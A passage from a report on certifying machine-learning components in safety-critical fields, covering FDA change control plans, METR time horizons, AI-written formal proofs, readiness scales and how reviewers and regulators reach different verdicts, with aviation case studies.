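| Modification protocol | Data, retraining, testing, pass marks and how to install the update | Find at least 99 percent of misplaced tubes, using images from hospitals that supplied no training data |
| Impact assessment | Benefits, risks and how to reduce the risks | Works in more hospitals, but could get worse on the original machines, so test those again |

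The plan can cover changes people make and changes the software makes automatically as it learns. It can apply to high-risk devices too, although the FDA encourages their manufacturers to discuss the plan with the agency early. The FDA may require a manufacturer to notify it if a device stops working as intended under the plan.

A manufacturer generally needs a new review for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or that makes a major change to the intended use, unless the authorised plan covers it. In the example, a retrained model that finds only 97 percent of misplaced tubes falls below the pass mark, so the plan does not allow the manufacturer to install it. A version that also detects collapsed lungs has a new use and would need its own application. Small changes that never required an application stay outside the plan, and the manufacturer just documents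 them.

Many medical devices reach the American market because their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a change control plan, the maker of the new one must compare it with the version that the FDA cleared, before any changes under the plan. This limits gradual drift, because a manufacturer cannot compare its product with a version that the agency never examined directly.

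The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025, also under the title *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The guidance is not binding, unlike the law behind it. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) reports that it includes a flowchart for deciding how to handle a change. Other countries may adopt such plans too. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators has finalised a document on how agencies can do so.

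This approach suits devices whose mistakes are common enough to count. If a manufacturer tests its software on 300 images of misplaced tubes and it misses none, the manufacturer can show by the rule of three that the software misses fewer than 1 percent. A hospital network could collect those images for every update. Nobody could test a flight control system this way, because each update would need billions of hours of testing.

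Even for a medical device, repeated testing creates a problem. The FDA wants test data that the algorithm has never seen in training, but a manufacturer can still try one candidate after another on the same test. Suppose each inadequate candidate has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck. If 20 of them take the test, and luck strikes each one independently, the chance that at least one passes is

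1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 percent

A plan should limit the number of test attempts or require fresh test data. Otherwise, the pass mark gives less protection with every update.

### What a 27-hour time horizon measures

The most widely quoted measure of how fast AI models improve is the time horizon, produced by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates them. In March 2025 the best public models had a time horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for November 2025. Someone who hears that a model can do 27 hours of work may well conclude that it is ready to monitor a power station for a shift.

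According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays skilled people to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI models then try the same tasks. METR fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the human time, and the 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50 percent. A 27-hour horizon therefore means that the model is expected to fail half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours, though the model itself usually works much faster.

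For OpenAI's GPT-5, the 50 percent horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, relayed METR's figure of 25 minutes for 80 percent success. METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones. The formula behind the curve gives a rough idea of what it would be. If H is the 50 percent horizon and t is the length of a task, the chance of success p satisfies

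ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b × ln(H ÷ t)

where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5's two horizons imply that b is about 0.81. The lower two rows of the table extend the same curve well beyond what METR measured.

| Chance of success | Length of task for GPT-5, in human time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | METR |
| 80% | 25 minutes | METR |
| 99% | About 30 seconds | Extrapolated |
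| 99.99% | About a tenth of a second | Extrapolated |

The last row is absurd, since no office task takes a person a tenth of a second, but it shows that a 50 percent horizon gives almost no information about the failure rates that safety engineers need. Pai's runway sign alert, a modest level D function, is allowed to miss only one sign in 5,000.

By the same calculation, a newer model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 5 hours and 99 percent of the time on tasks of about 6 minutes, if b were the same. So reliability on a task of fixed length improves as the horizon grows. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced the measure, attributes the growth mainly to models being more reliable and adapting better to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Capability and reliability are related, but a large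 gain in capability can still leave reliability far short of a safety standard.

Neither the 50 nor the 80 percent figure can serve as a safety failure rate. Both are measured per task, whereas a safety case usually needs the rate of dangerous failures per hour or per demand. They also treat all failures alike, so a program that fails a test and a program that deletes the plant's alarm settings each count as one failed task. METR chose self-contained tasks with clear success criteria, and its researchers found that models do worse on messier ones. The tasks were not chosen to represent a reactor control room or a road junction.

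Failures also cluster on particular tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would rarely help with a task it always fails, just as a second look at the same glare rarely helps a camera. METR's evaluation uses about 1,000 runs. Even if a model passed every run, and the runs were independent, we could only rule out failure rates above 0.3 percent by the rule of three, which is 15 times Pai's limit.

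Results in one field are weak evidence about another. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the time-horizon method to other activities, including self-driving and using a computer. Horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software work, partly because the models were poor at perception, which many safety-critical roles require.

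Statisticians have also questioned how literally to take AI time horizons. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI models on 228 tasks. He found that tasks that take humans about 30 minutes are hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take about 2 minutes, so progress from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time barely changed under different assumptions, but that a systematic error in the human task times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. With an error that large, a horizon measured at 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The evidence for rapid improvement is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular horizon.

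The improvement is also uneven. METR's November evaluation included tasks that call for judgement, and in one, models had to design new evaluations of AI. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. This matters for safety work because much of the difficulty in assessing a learned component is deciding what to test.

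### Proofs that AI writes

AI is speeding up another part of safety work considerably. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries in a project with its partner Theorem. In some cases it first had to fix bugs it had found. Proofs like these used to take years of expert work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, for example, took 20 person-years.

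A separate program guards against hallucination by checking every step of the proof and rejecting any that does not follow. Reviewers therefore don't have to trust Claude's reasoning, but they do have to read the statement Claude proved. For one library used with RISC-V, a type of processor, the proofs show that single-threaded test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. They don't show whether the programs behave correctly when they don't crash, or what happens with larger inputs.

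These proofs verify only conventional code, so the obstacles to verifying neural networks remain. An engineer could prove that the code running a pedestrian detector never makes a memory error, but the detector could still miss a child, because that mistake would come from the network's weights.

The proofs could nevertheless help people who want to use learned components behind safeguards. A monitor that stops a factory robot before it gets within a metre of an obstacle is usually conventional code, as are many fallbacks. If a proof takes weeks instead of years, more developers can use one. Language models can also help write the requirement. The National Academies committee found them effective at translating ordinary language into formal specifications. An engineer still has to check that the formal version means the same as the original. A valid proof that the robot will "stop within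 one metre of an obstacle" would be dangerous if the designers wanted it to stop at least a metre away.

### Wait, write general rules, or freeze the model

Some reviewers conclude that regulators should wait for better verification methods. Waiting makes sense if those methods are catching up. In 2024 verification was orders of magnitude behind the best perception models, and if the models grow as fast as the verification tools improve, the gap will never close. But if a network stays fixed, whether it has 300 units or 30,000, each improvement in the tools brings it closer to a full proof. Waiting is therefore more useful to a developer who has settled on a particular network than to one who intends to deploy whatever is newest when the wait ends.

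Faster proofs of conventional code may shorten the wait for systems that get most of their safety from a monitor, but they help much less when safety depends on the network itself.

A second group would write rules that do not mention any technique, so that the next invention doesn't make them obsolete. The FDA is considering a similar approach for medical devices that use generative AI, which produces new text or images. In August, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper saying that these devices may bring "unique risks" compared with earlier software. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* calls the proposal "competency-based". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes the proposal's two scales, which measure how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The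 Chamber, a business lobby, supports the scales but wants the agency to refine them.

Both questions would apply to any technology. A chatbot that explains a blood test to a patient would rank low on independence, and a system that orders drugs by itself would rank high on both scales. No one would have to rewrite the scales if a better language model replaced the old one.

Such rules specify how much evidence an applicant needs but not what counts as evidence. Engineers learned nothing useful about neural networks from test coverage, even though it looks like a general requirement. The York team's method needed changes before it worked for programs that learn by trial and error, and EASA is taking up techniques one after another for similar reasons. It would be sensible to put the permitted risk in lasting rules and the methods of proof in guidance that the regulator can replace quickly.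 Replacing it quickly will be hard, given how late ED-324 is.

The remaining option is to approve a frozen version and treat any retraining as a new design. The evidence then still applies to the product in use, and Dmitriev and colleagues fitted a network into the existing aviation standard on this basis. The drawback is losing the improvements that retraining would have brought, and the size of that loss depends on how well the developer can detect a bad update.

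Say that 95 percent of updates halve the rate of dangerous failures, and the other 5 percent multiply it by ten. With the frozen version's rate set at 1, the average rate after an update is

0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.975

so updating is hardly better than doing nothing. If tests catch four out of five bad updates, and the developer then keeps the old version, the average falls to

0.95 × 0.5 + 0.04 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.615

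In this example, most of the benefit of updating comes from the tests. A developer who cannot measure whether an update has made things worse should freeze the model, however promising the new one looks. Developers are in this position in most roles where failure would be catastrophic, because the failures are too rare to count. A developer of X-ray software can count the software's mistakes, so a change control plan is better there than a permanent freeze.

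General-purpose models can also be hard to freeze, because many companies use them over the internet and the supplier may change or withdraw them. A manufacturer that wants a frozen version needs either a contract that guarantees one or its own copy of the weights.

Even a frozen model can become unsafe as conditions change. Cities change their road layouts, new kinds of scooter appear, and hospitals replace their scanners. A detector that met its target when the regulator approved it can end up working outside its operating domain. A regulator who approves a frozen version should therefore set a date by which the operator must show, from recent data, that conditions still match those in the safety case.

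## How reviewers reach different verdicts from the same evidence

Two competent reviewers can study the same frozen model, test results and safety rule and still disagree about whether the model is ready, partly because of their professional training. The National Academies committee found that machine learning researchers and safety engineers have different methods, standards and cultures, and must reconcile them if machine learning is to fulfil its promise in physical systems. Machine learning researchers don't generally model the whole system, write formal specifications or carry out failure mode and effect analysis, in which engineers ask how each part could fail and what would happen next.

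### One test report, two readings

Suppose a developer reports that a new pedestrian detector found the person in 98 percent of 20,000 test pictures, up from 97 percent for the old version. A machine learning researcher would notice that errors had fallen by a third, from 600 to 400, then ask whether any test pictures had leaked into the training data and whether the gain survives retraining the network from a different random start. If the answers are good, the researcher would conclude that the new method works.

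A safety engineer would want to see the 400 failures. Suppose 500 of the pictures show rain at night, and the detector missed the pedestrian in 150 of them. The detector would then miss 30 percent of pedestrians on rainy nights and 1.3 percent the rest of the time. The engineer would ask how often the car will drive on rainy nights, whether radar would detect the pedestrians it missed, and who chose the pass mark and when. The report includes none of this information, so the engineer cannot call the detector ready, no matter how large the improvement is.

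Both sets of questions matter. An engineer who has never trained a network may not think to check whether test pictures leaked into the training data, and such a leak would make the 98 percent meaningless.

The two groups also use the same words differently. Doyle, Tucci and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues*, gathered 248 concerns about trust and adoption from experts in engineering, computing, medicine, aerospace and defence. They found that many of the main terms were defined inconsistently or ambiguously in the literature. "Testing and validation", for example, often means checking a model on data held back from its own data set. A researcher can therefore truthfully call a detector validated even though a safety engineer would say that nobody has tried it outside the laboratory.

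### Nine levels of maturity

Funding bodies and project managers often try to avoid such confusion by using technology readiness levels, a nine-step scale from NASA. Some organisations adapt the definitions to their own products, according to *Appendix VIII*, a guide from GAO, the US Congress's audit office. In *RAIL*, Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026) merged three earlier frameworks into a version for AI.

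| Level | Conventional technology | Version for AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles observed | Principles stated, no experiment yet |
| 2 | Concept formulated | First experiments on sample or artificial data |
| 3 | Proof of concept | Measured results on a benchmark or in simulation |
| 4 | Parts work in the laboratory | Model, data and interfaces work together under controlled conditions |
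| 5 | Parts work in realistic conditions | Works on real data from the intended use |
| 6 | Prototype shown in realistic conditions | Works as part of a larger process, shown to people outside the research team |
| 7 | Prototype shown in actual use | Pilot or shadow trial in actual use |
| 8 | System complete and qualified | Verified in full and, in regulated fields, certified |
| 9 | Proven in operation | Sustained use, with monitoring and a process for retraining |

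Any verdict on readiness, including a technology readiness level, applies to one use. NOAA Fisheries' *Assessing Technology Readiness* (2026) puts radar at level 9 for avoiding other ships but at levels 2 to 3 for avoiding whales.

Reviewers can agree on every fact and still reach different verdicts if they use different readiness scales. Vasquez and colleagues describe a defence framework that also considers governance, data and the people who will use the system. Commercial systems at level 9 on the ordinary scale can score as low as level 1 under that framework.

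### A classifier that assigns the levels

RAIL, the classifier that Vasquez and colleagues built, uses language models to rate a written description of an AI project. One model picks the highest level that the evidence supports, ignoring plans and promises. Six others each look for one kind of gap: in the specification, the existence of data, its quality, its legality, expert knowledge or the algorithm. Each returns a cap of 9 if it finds no stated gap, or 6 or 4 if it finds one. Ordinary program code then takes the lowest number:

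level = min(evidence level, six caps, regulatory cap)

The regulatory cap is 7 for an uncertified system in a regulated field, and 9 otherwise. A runway sign reader on trial at an airport might have evidence for level 7. If its developers admitted a serious gap in their data, the result would be 4. A final model, the "chief expert", can lower the result but not raise it.

The researchers tested RAIL on ten master's and doctoral theses from one Mexican institution, using a single language model, Qwen3. No experts had rated the theses, so the test could not measure how well RAIL agrees with people. It did show how much the choice of scale affects the ratings. When the model worked alone, it gave the theses an average of 4.7 on the original scale and 6.2 on a European adaptation for AI. On the European scale, it placed six theses at level 7, which means a prototype in actual use. One of the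 six described a system that had reconstructed a single object with a real camera.

With the new rules, the model gave an average score of 4.7 alone and 4.5 as a RAIL panel. The panel lowered the scores of two theses from 5 to 4. In one, on detecting tomatoes, the data-quality model found a sentence stating that the validation pictures were unbalanced, which the model working alone had missed.

RAIL treats missing evidence as neutral, which would be a weakness in safety work. The tomato thesis lost a level because its author was candid about the balance, and it would have kept that level if the author had never checked. A certification engineer has to count missing evidence against the applicant.

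There is little evidence on how well human raters agree. *A Generalized Technology Readiness Level Scale for Measuring Technology Maturity*, a pilot study by Malcolm Townes, reports that ratings on NASA's scale probably vary from person to person and that nobody has thoroughly validated the scale. Vasquez and colleagues cite an earlier language-model assistant that rated eight real prototypes. It matched the experts exactly on four and came within one level on three more, though one level can be the difference between a laboratory result and a trial on real data.

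Raters can agree more closely when they have specific criteria. In trials of a draft international standard for assessing how companies develop software, independent assessors gave very similar ratings on a four-point scale. But their agreement doesn't show that they were right, since assessors with the same training can make the same mistake.

### Twelve experts and one safety function

Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, asked 12 experts from several European countries to estimate how likely a safety function was to fail when needed. The experts all knew safety-rated systems, and some had assessed them for many years. They made their estimates after a 20-minute presentation based on a case study from a European nuclear research project. They could then ask for more information individually, see what everyone else had been given, and finally discuss their decisions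 as a group.

Three of the 12 reviewers doubted the system so much that they gave it a very high failure rate. The others were about 90 percent confident that it met safety integrity level 2 or better, which for a function used on demand means failing less than once in 100 demands. Yet their average estimate of the failure probability was 0.01, which is the boundary between levels 1 and 2.

These two results are compatible because a small chance of a very bad system pulls up the average. For instance, a reviewer might be 90 percent sure that the system fails on 0.3 percent of demands, and think that otherwise it fails on 7.3 percent. The average is

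0.9 × 0.003 + 0.1 × 0.073 = 0.01

This reviewer could report three different verdicts without changing any belief. The most likely failure rate, 0.3 percent, is comfortably within level 2. The average is on the boundary. A cautious reviewer might also refuse to guess how bad the bad case is. Bloomfield and colleagues show that someone who has a doubt x that the failure probability is below y can guarantee only that the overall probability is no more than

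x + y − xy

With x = 0.1 and y = 0.01, this comes to 0.109, which is too high even for level 1. So two reviewers who disagree by a level or more may only be summarising the same doubt in different ways.

Assessors already correct for this informally. If the evidence points to level 2, many will accept only a claim of level 1. At Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, doubts about how developers had written the reactor protection software led assessors to raise the judged failure probability tenfold.

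The experiment was small and covered one system, and nobody knew the true failure rate, so it cannot show whether the three doubters were too pessimistic. Bloomfield and colleagues ran it mainly to check that experts' beliefs are lopsided in this way. Still, it is direct evidence that a quarter of a qualified panel can reject what the rest find fairly convincing. Reviewers of learned components have even less evidence, which is why disputes over Bayesian priors are so hard to settle.

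### What aviation professionals told EASA

*Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports a much larger survey for EASA. Over three weeks ending in January 2024, aviation professionals whose work involved or was affected by AI rated their comfort with, trust in and acceptance of eight hypothetical uses of it, each from 1 to 7. EASA counted 231 valid respondents, of whom about 80 percent worked in technical jobs in the industry and 17 percent for national aviation authorities.

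| Imaginary use of AI | Average of the three ratings |
|---|---|
| Assigning airlines to airport terminals | 4.88 |
| Working alongside an air traffic controller | 4.71 |
| Assigning crew to flights | 4.56 |
| Starting a go-around, in which a pilot abandons a landing | 4.46 |
| Recognising speech on the radio | 4.43 |
| Helping to decide whether an aircraft is fit to fly | 4.36 |
| Monitoring a lone pilot's body for signs of overload | 4.18 |
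| Taking over a controller's role, at the risk of deskilling | Lowest of the eight (comfort alone: 3.62) |

EASA (2025) announced that professionals had rated their acceptance at 4.4 out of 7, but in the full report, 4.4 is the average of all three ratings, and acceptance alone is 4.34. The announcement also said that about two-thirds of respondents had rejected at least one use, but the actual figure was 171 of 231, or 74 percent.

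Berlenga describes the results as slightly positive, taking 3.5 as the middle of the scale. The middle of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4, so the average was only 0.4 above neutral. Berlenga also sees no strongly polarised opinions, but an average near the middle can hide them. Answers about a system that monitors a lone pilot's body were spread almost evenly across the scale: 25 people were not at all comfortable, 35 were totally comfortable, and between 24 and 30 chose each of the five ratings in between. These people had read the same short description, so they disagreed about the idea itself.

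The 74 percent figure also needs careful interpretation. If each respondent had an independent 15 percent chance of rejecting each of the eight uses, about 73 percent would still reject at least one. A large majority can therefore reject at least one use even if most people accept most of them.

The survey provides little evidence about technical readiness. EASA designed the scenarios to raise ethical questions such as privacy, fairness and the loss of skills. Berlenga sorted 2,395 points from the respondents' objections. Only 6 percent were about AI putting aviation safety at risk, although another 30 percent were about the AI system itself, including its performance. Some objections were about employers. No test result would change the mind of one respondent, who distrusted the AI and added, "I trust management and regulators even less".

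The respondents were also volunteers, many of them recruited through EASA's own AI community. The headline averages combine answers from industry staff and the 40 or so people from national authorities, so they cannot show whether the two groups disagree.

### The certainty trough

Sociologists have tried to explain such patterns by people's relationship to a technology. For *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), Donald MacKenzie interviewed people involved with nuclear missile guidance. The engineers and scientists who produced the accuracy figures were fairly uncertain because they knew how many assumptions had gone into them. Managers and military users who were committed to the missiles but did not do this work were the most confident. Outsiders who distrusted the institutions or favoured a rival technology, such as bombers, had the greatest doubts. MacKenzie called this pattern the certainty trough,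 because a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work dips in the middle, where the confident group sits.

The dispute over autonomous weapons fits only loosely. Amodei, whose company makes the models, doubted their reliability, while the defence department, a committed user, wanted no such restriction. But Amodei runs the company and isn't one of the engineers who test its models, and the department didn't say in its public reply how reliable it thought they were.

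Pilots are harder to place on MacKenzie's curve. They use cockpit automation every day, which might put them in the confident middle, yet their organisations are among its sharpest critics. One could fit them into MacKenzie's account by treating them as supporters of a rival arrangement, the two-pilot cockpit. That is plausible, but it shows how easily one can place people on the curve after hearing their opinions. MacKenzie also sketched the curve rather than plotting it from measurements. It is most useful as practical advice. A certification engineer who has heard only from an applicant's managers should ask to speak to the people who ran the tests.

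### Why a test cannot vouch for itself

John Downer, another sociologist, studied tests in which engineers fire dead birds into a running jet engine. In *When the Chick Hits the Fan* (2007), Downer argues that such a test is informative only if it represents real flight in the ways that matter. Somebody has to decide how heavy the birds should be, how many to use and how fast to fire them. Engineers can run further tests to check those choices, but each one depends on its own assumptions about what is representative, so at some point they have to rely on judgement. In 2009, Canada geese disabled both engines of an airliner over New York. The geese were heavier than the birds the engines had been required to withstand.

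In *Rational Accidents* (2024), Downer credits the reliability of airliners largely to long service experience, including lessons from crashes, with designs that change slowly. Engineers can trust tests of a new airliner because it closely resembles older ones whose record they know. On this account, no number of passed tests can justify the same confidence in a radically new design.

Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones supports the argument. Whatever tests the company had run on its software fix did not represent the autumn's lane closures well enough.

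Automated driving's record on city streets is a partial counterexample. Within a few years, a new system whose software changes often has had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. However, most of the evidence came from service, as Downer says it must. It also concerns crashes common enough to count, not failures that must happen less than once in a billion hours.

Safety nets for collision avoidance come closest to avoiding this disagreement, because their developers checked every entry in a table rather than a sample. But someone still had to judge that the table represented real encounters between aircraft.

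### Who gains and who gets the blame

Reviewers also stand to gain or lose from the verdict. Manufacturers earn money from an approval but not from a delay. Pilots' unions represent people whose jobs depend on keeping pilots in the cockpit. Researchers can win grants for problems that remain unsolved. These interests don't make their arguments wrong, and each group knows things that the others don't. Manufacturers, for example, have the best test data, and pilots know how tired people behave at four in the morning.

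Regulators face a subtler pressure. If they approve a system and it kills someone, the victim has a name and there will be an inquiry. If they delay a system that would have saved lives, nobody can say whose. A regulator who expects k times as much blame for a bad approval as for an equally harmful delay would protect itself by approving only when its confidence that the system is beneficial exceeds

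k ÷ (k + 1)

Suppose regulators want to minimize the blame they can expect. If they would be blamed equally for approving an unsafe system and rejecting a safe one, they would approve a system once they were more than 50 percent confident it was safe. If approving an unsafe system would bring nine times as much blame, that threshold would be 90 percent. Two regulators who were both 80 percent confident could therefore reach opposite decisions from the same evidence.

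The blame argument plausibly explains caution, but regulators do not always behave this way. Rosekind headed the US road safety regulator when he asked how many lives might be lost by waiting. Regulators can also face pressure to approve. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, congressional investigators criticised the FAA for leaving too much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing employees. An agency that depends on a manufacturer for expertise, and hears from it every week, may find it harder to refuse approval than the blame argument implies.

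### One pilot awake

A dispute over cockpit crews shows how these influences affect verdicts on a single study, although the dispute concerns automation in general rather than machine learning. Airbus and Dassault had proposed that one pilot could fly an airliner alone during the cruise while the other slept. Reuters' *European regulator rules out single-pilot flying by 2030* reported that EASA was considering limited flying of this kind from as early as 2027. The pilots' association ECA opposed the idea in a position paper before the study's results were available.

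In a study commissioned by EASA and led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, researchers reviewed the literature, surveyed pilots, interviewed manufacturers and ran experiments in A320 and A350 simulators, with solo periods of up to 150 minutes. In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) concluded that a level of safety equivalent to two-pilot flying "can currently not be demonstrated".

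One problem was that a lone pilot might fall ill. In an earlier simulation, a colleague took 90 seconds on average to notice, and the researchers judged that existing sensors could not detect the full range of symptoms as well as a colleague could. A pilot can also think less clearly for up to 35 minutes after waking. A lone pilot also has no one to catch mistakes. In one simulator session, a pilot flying alone made an error in choosing a diversion airport, and the crew corrected it only after the other pilot returned.

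Some results were less worrying. Crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted solo period as otherwise, though the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started. The experiment on waking had few participants, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

Rutten and colleagues wrote repeatedly that they could not estimate how well the manufacturers' new support systems would work, because the manufacturers had not supplied the details. A reviewer who puts the burden of proof on the manufacturers would count that against them, while one who wanted proof of harm before ruling out the idea would not find it in the study, because "cannot be demonstrated" doesn't mean "shown to be more dangerous".

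The pilots saw the study as a vindication. ECA said its concerns were "real, substantiated, and now supported by science", and called the push for smaller crews commercially driven. The study supports ECA's main concerns, although it tested the concept only as far as the available information allowed. The researchers expected little economic benefit under current limits on pilots' working hours, so a commercial case would depend largely on relaxing those limits, which the pilots also fear.

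The manufacturers had argued that highly automated aircraft, with new systems and procedures, could make up for the missing pilot. They could fairly reply that the study assessed today's cockpit, not the one they plan to build. EASA itself said it had used the current cockpit design as the reference for its conclusion. It decided to focus on a "smart cockpit" that would monitor pilots and reduce their workload, and to have its benefits demonstrated first in normal two-pilot flights.

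The subject was sensitive enough that the project limited its public communication. Ferraiuolo (2025) reports in *Final report on stakeholder engagement* that the team dropped its planned LinkedIn account at EASA's request, and that EASA decided against presentations at public events. The project instead consulted privately with a group that included pilots' organisations, Airbus, Dassault and Embraer. This allowed both pilots and manufacturers to give their views, but it also meant less scrutiny from independent researchers, whom EASA and the project decided not to involve.

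Better data would not remove every disagreement, because the parties judge new cockpits by different standards. EASA's project looked for at least the same level of safety as today. A working paper submitted to the ICAO Assembly objected that the concept lacked "proof of increased safety", and ECA says that new cockpit technology must improve safety and not replace a pilot. A smart cockpit that let one pilot fly exactly as safely as two would therefore fail ECA's standard even though it met the project's.
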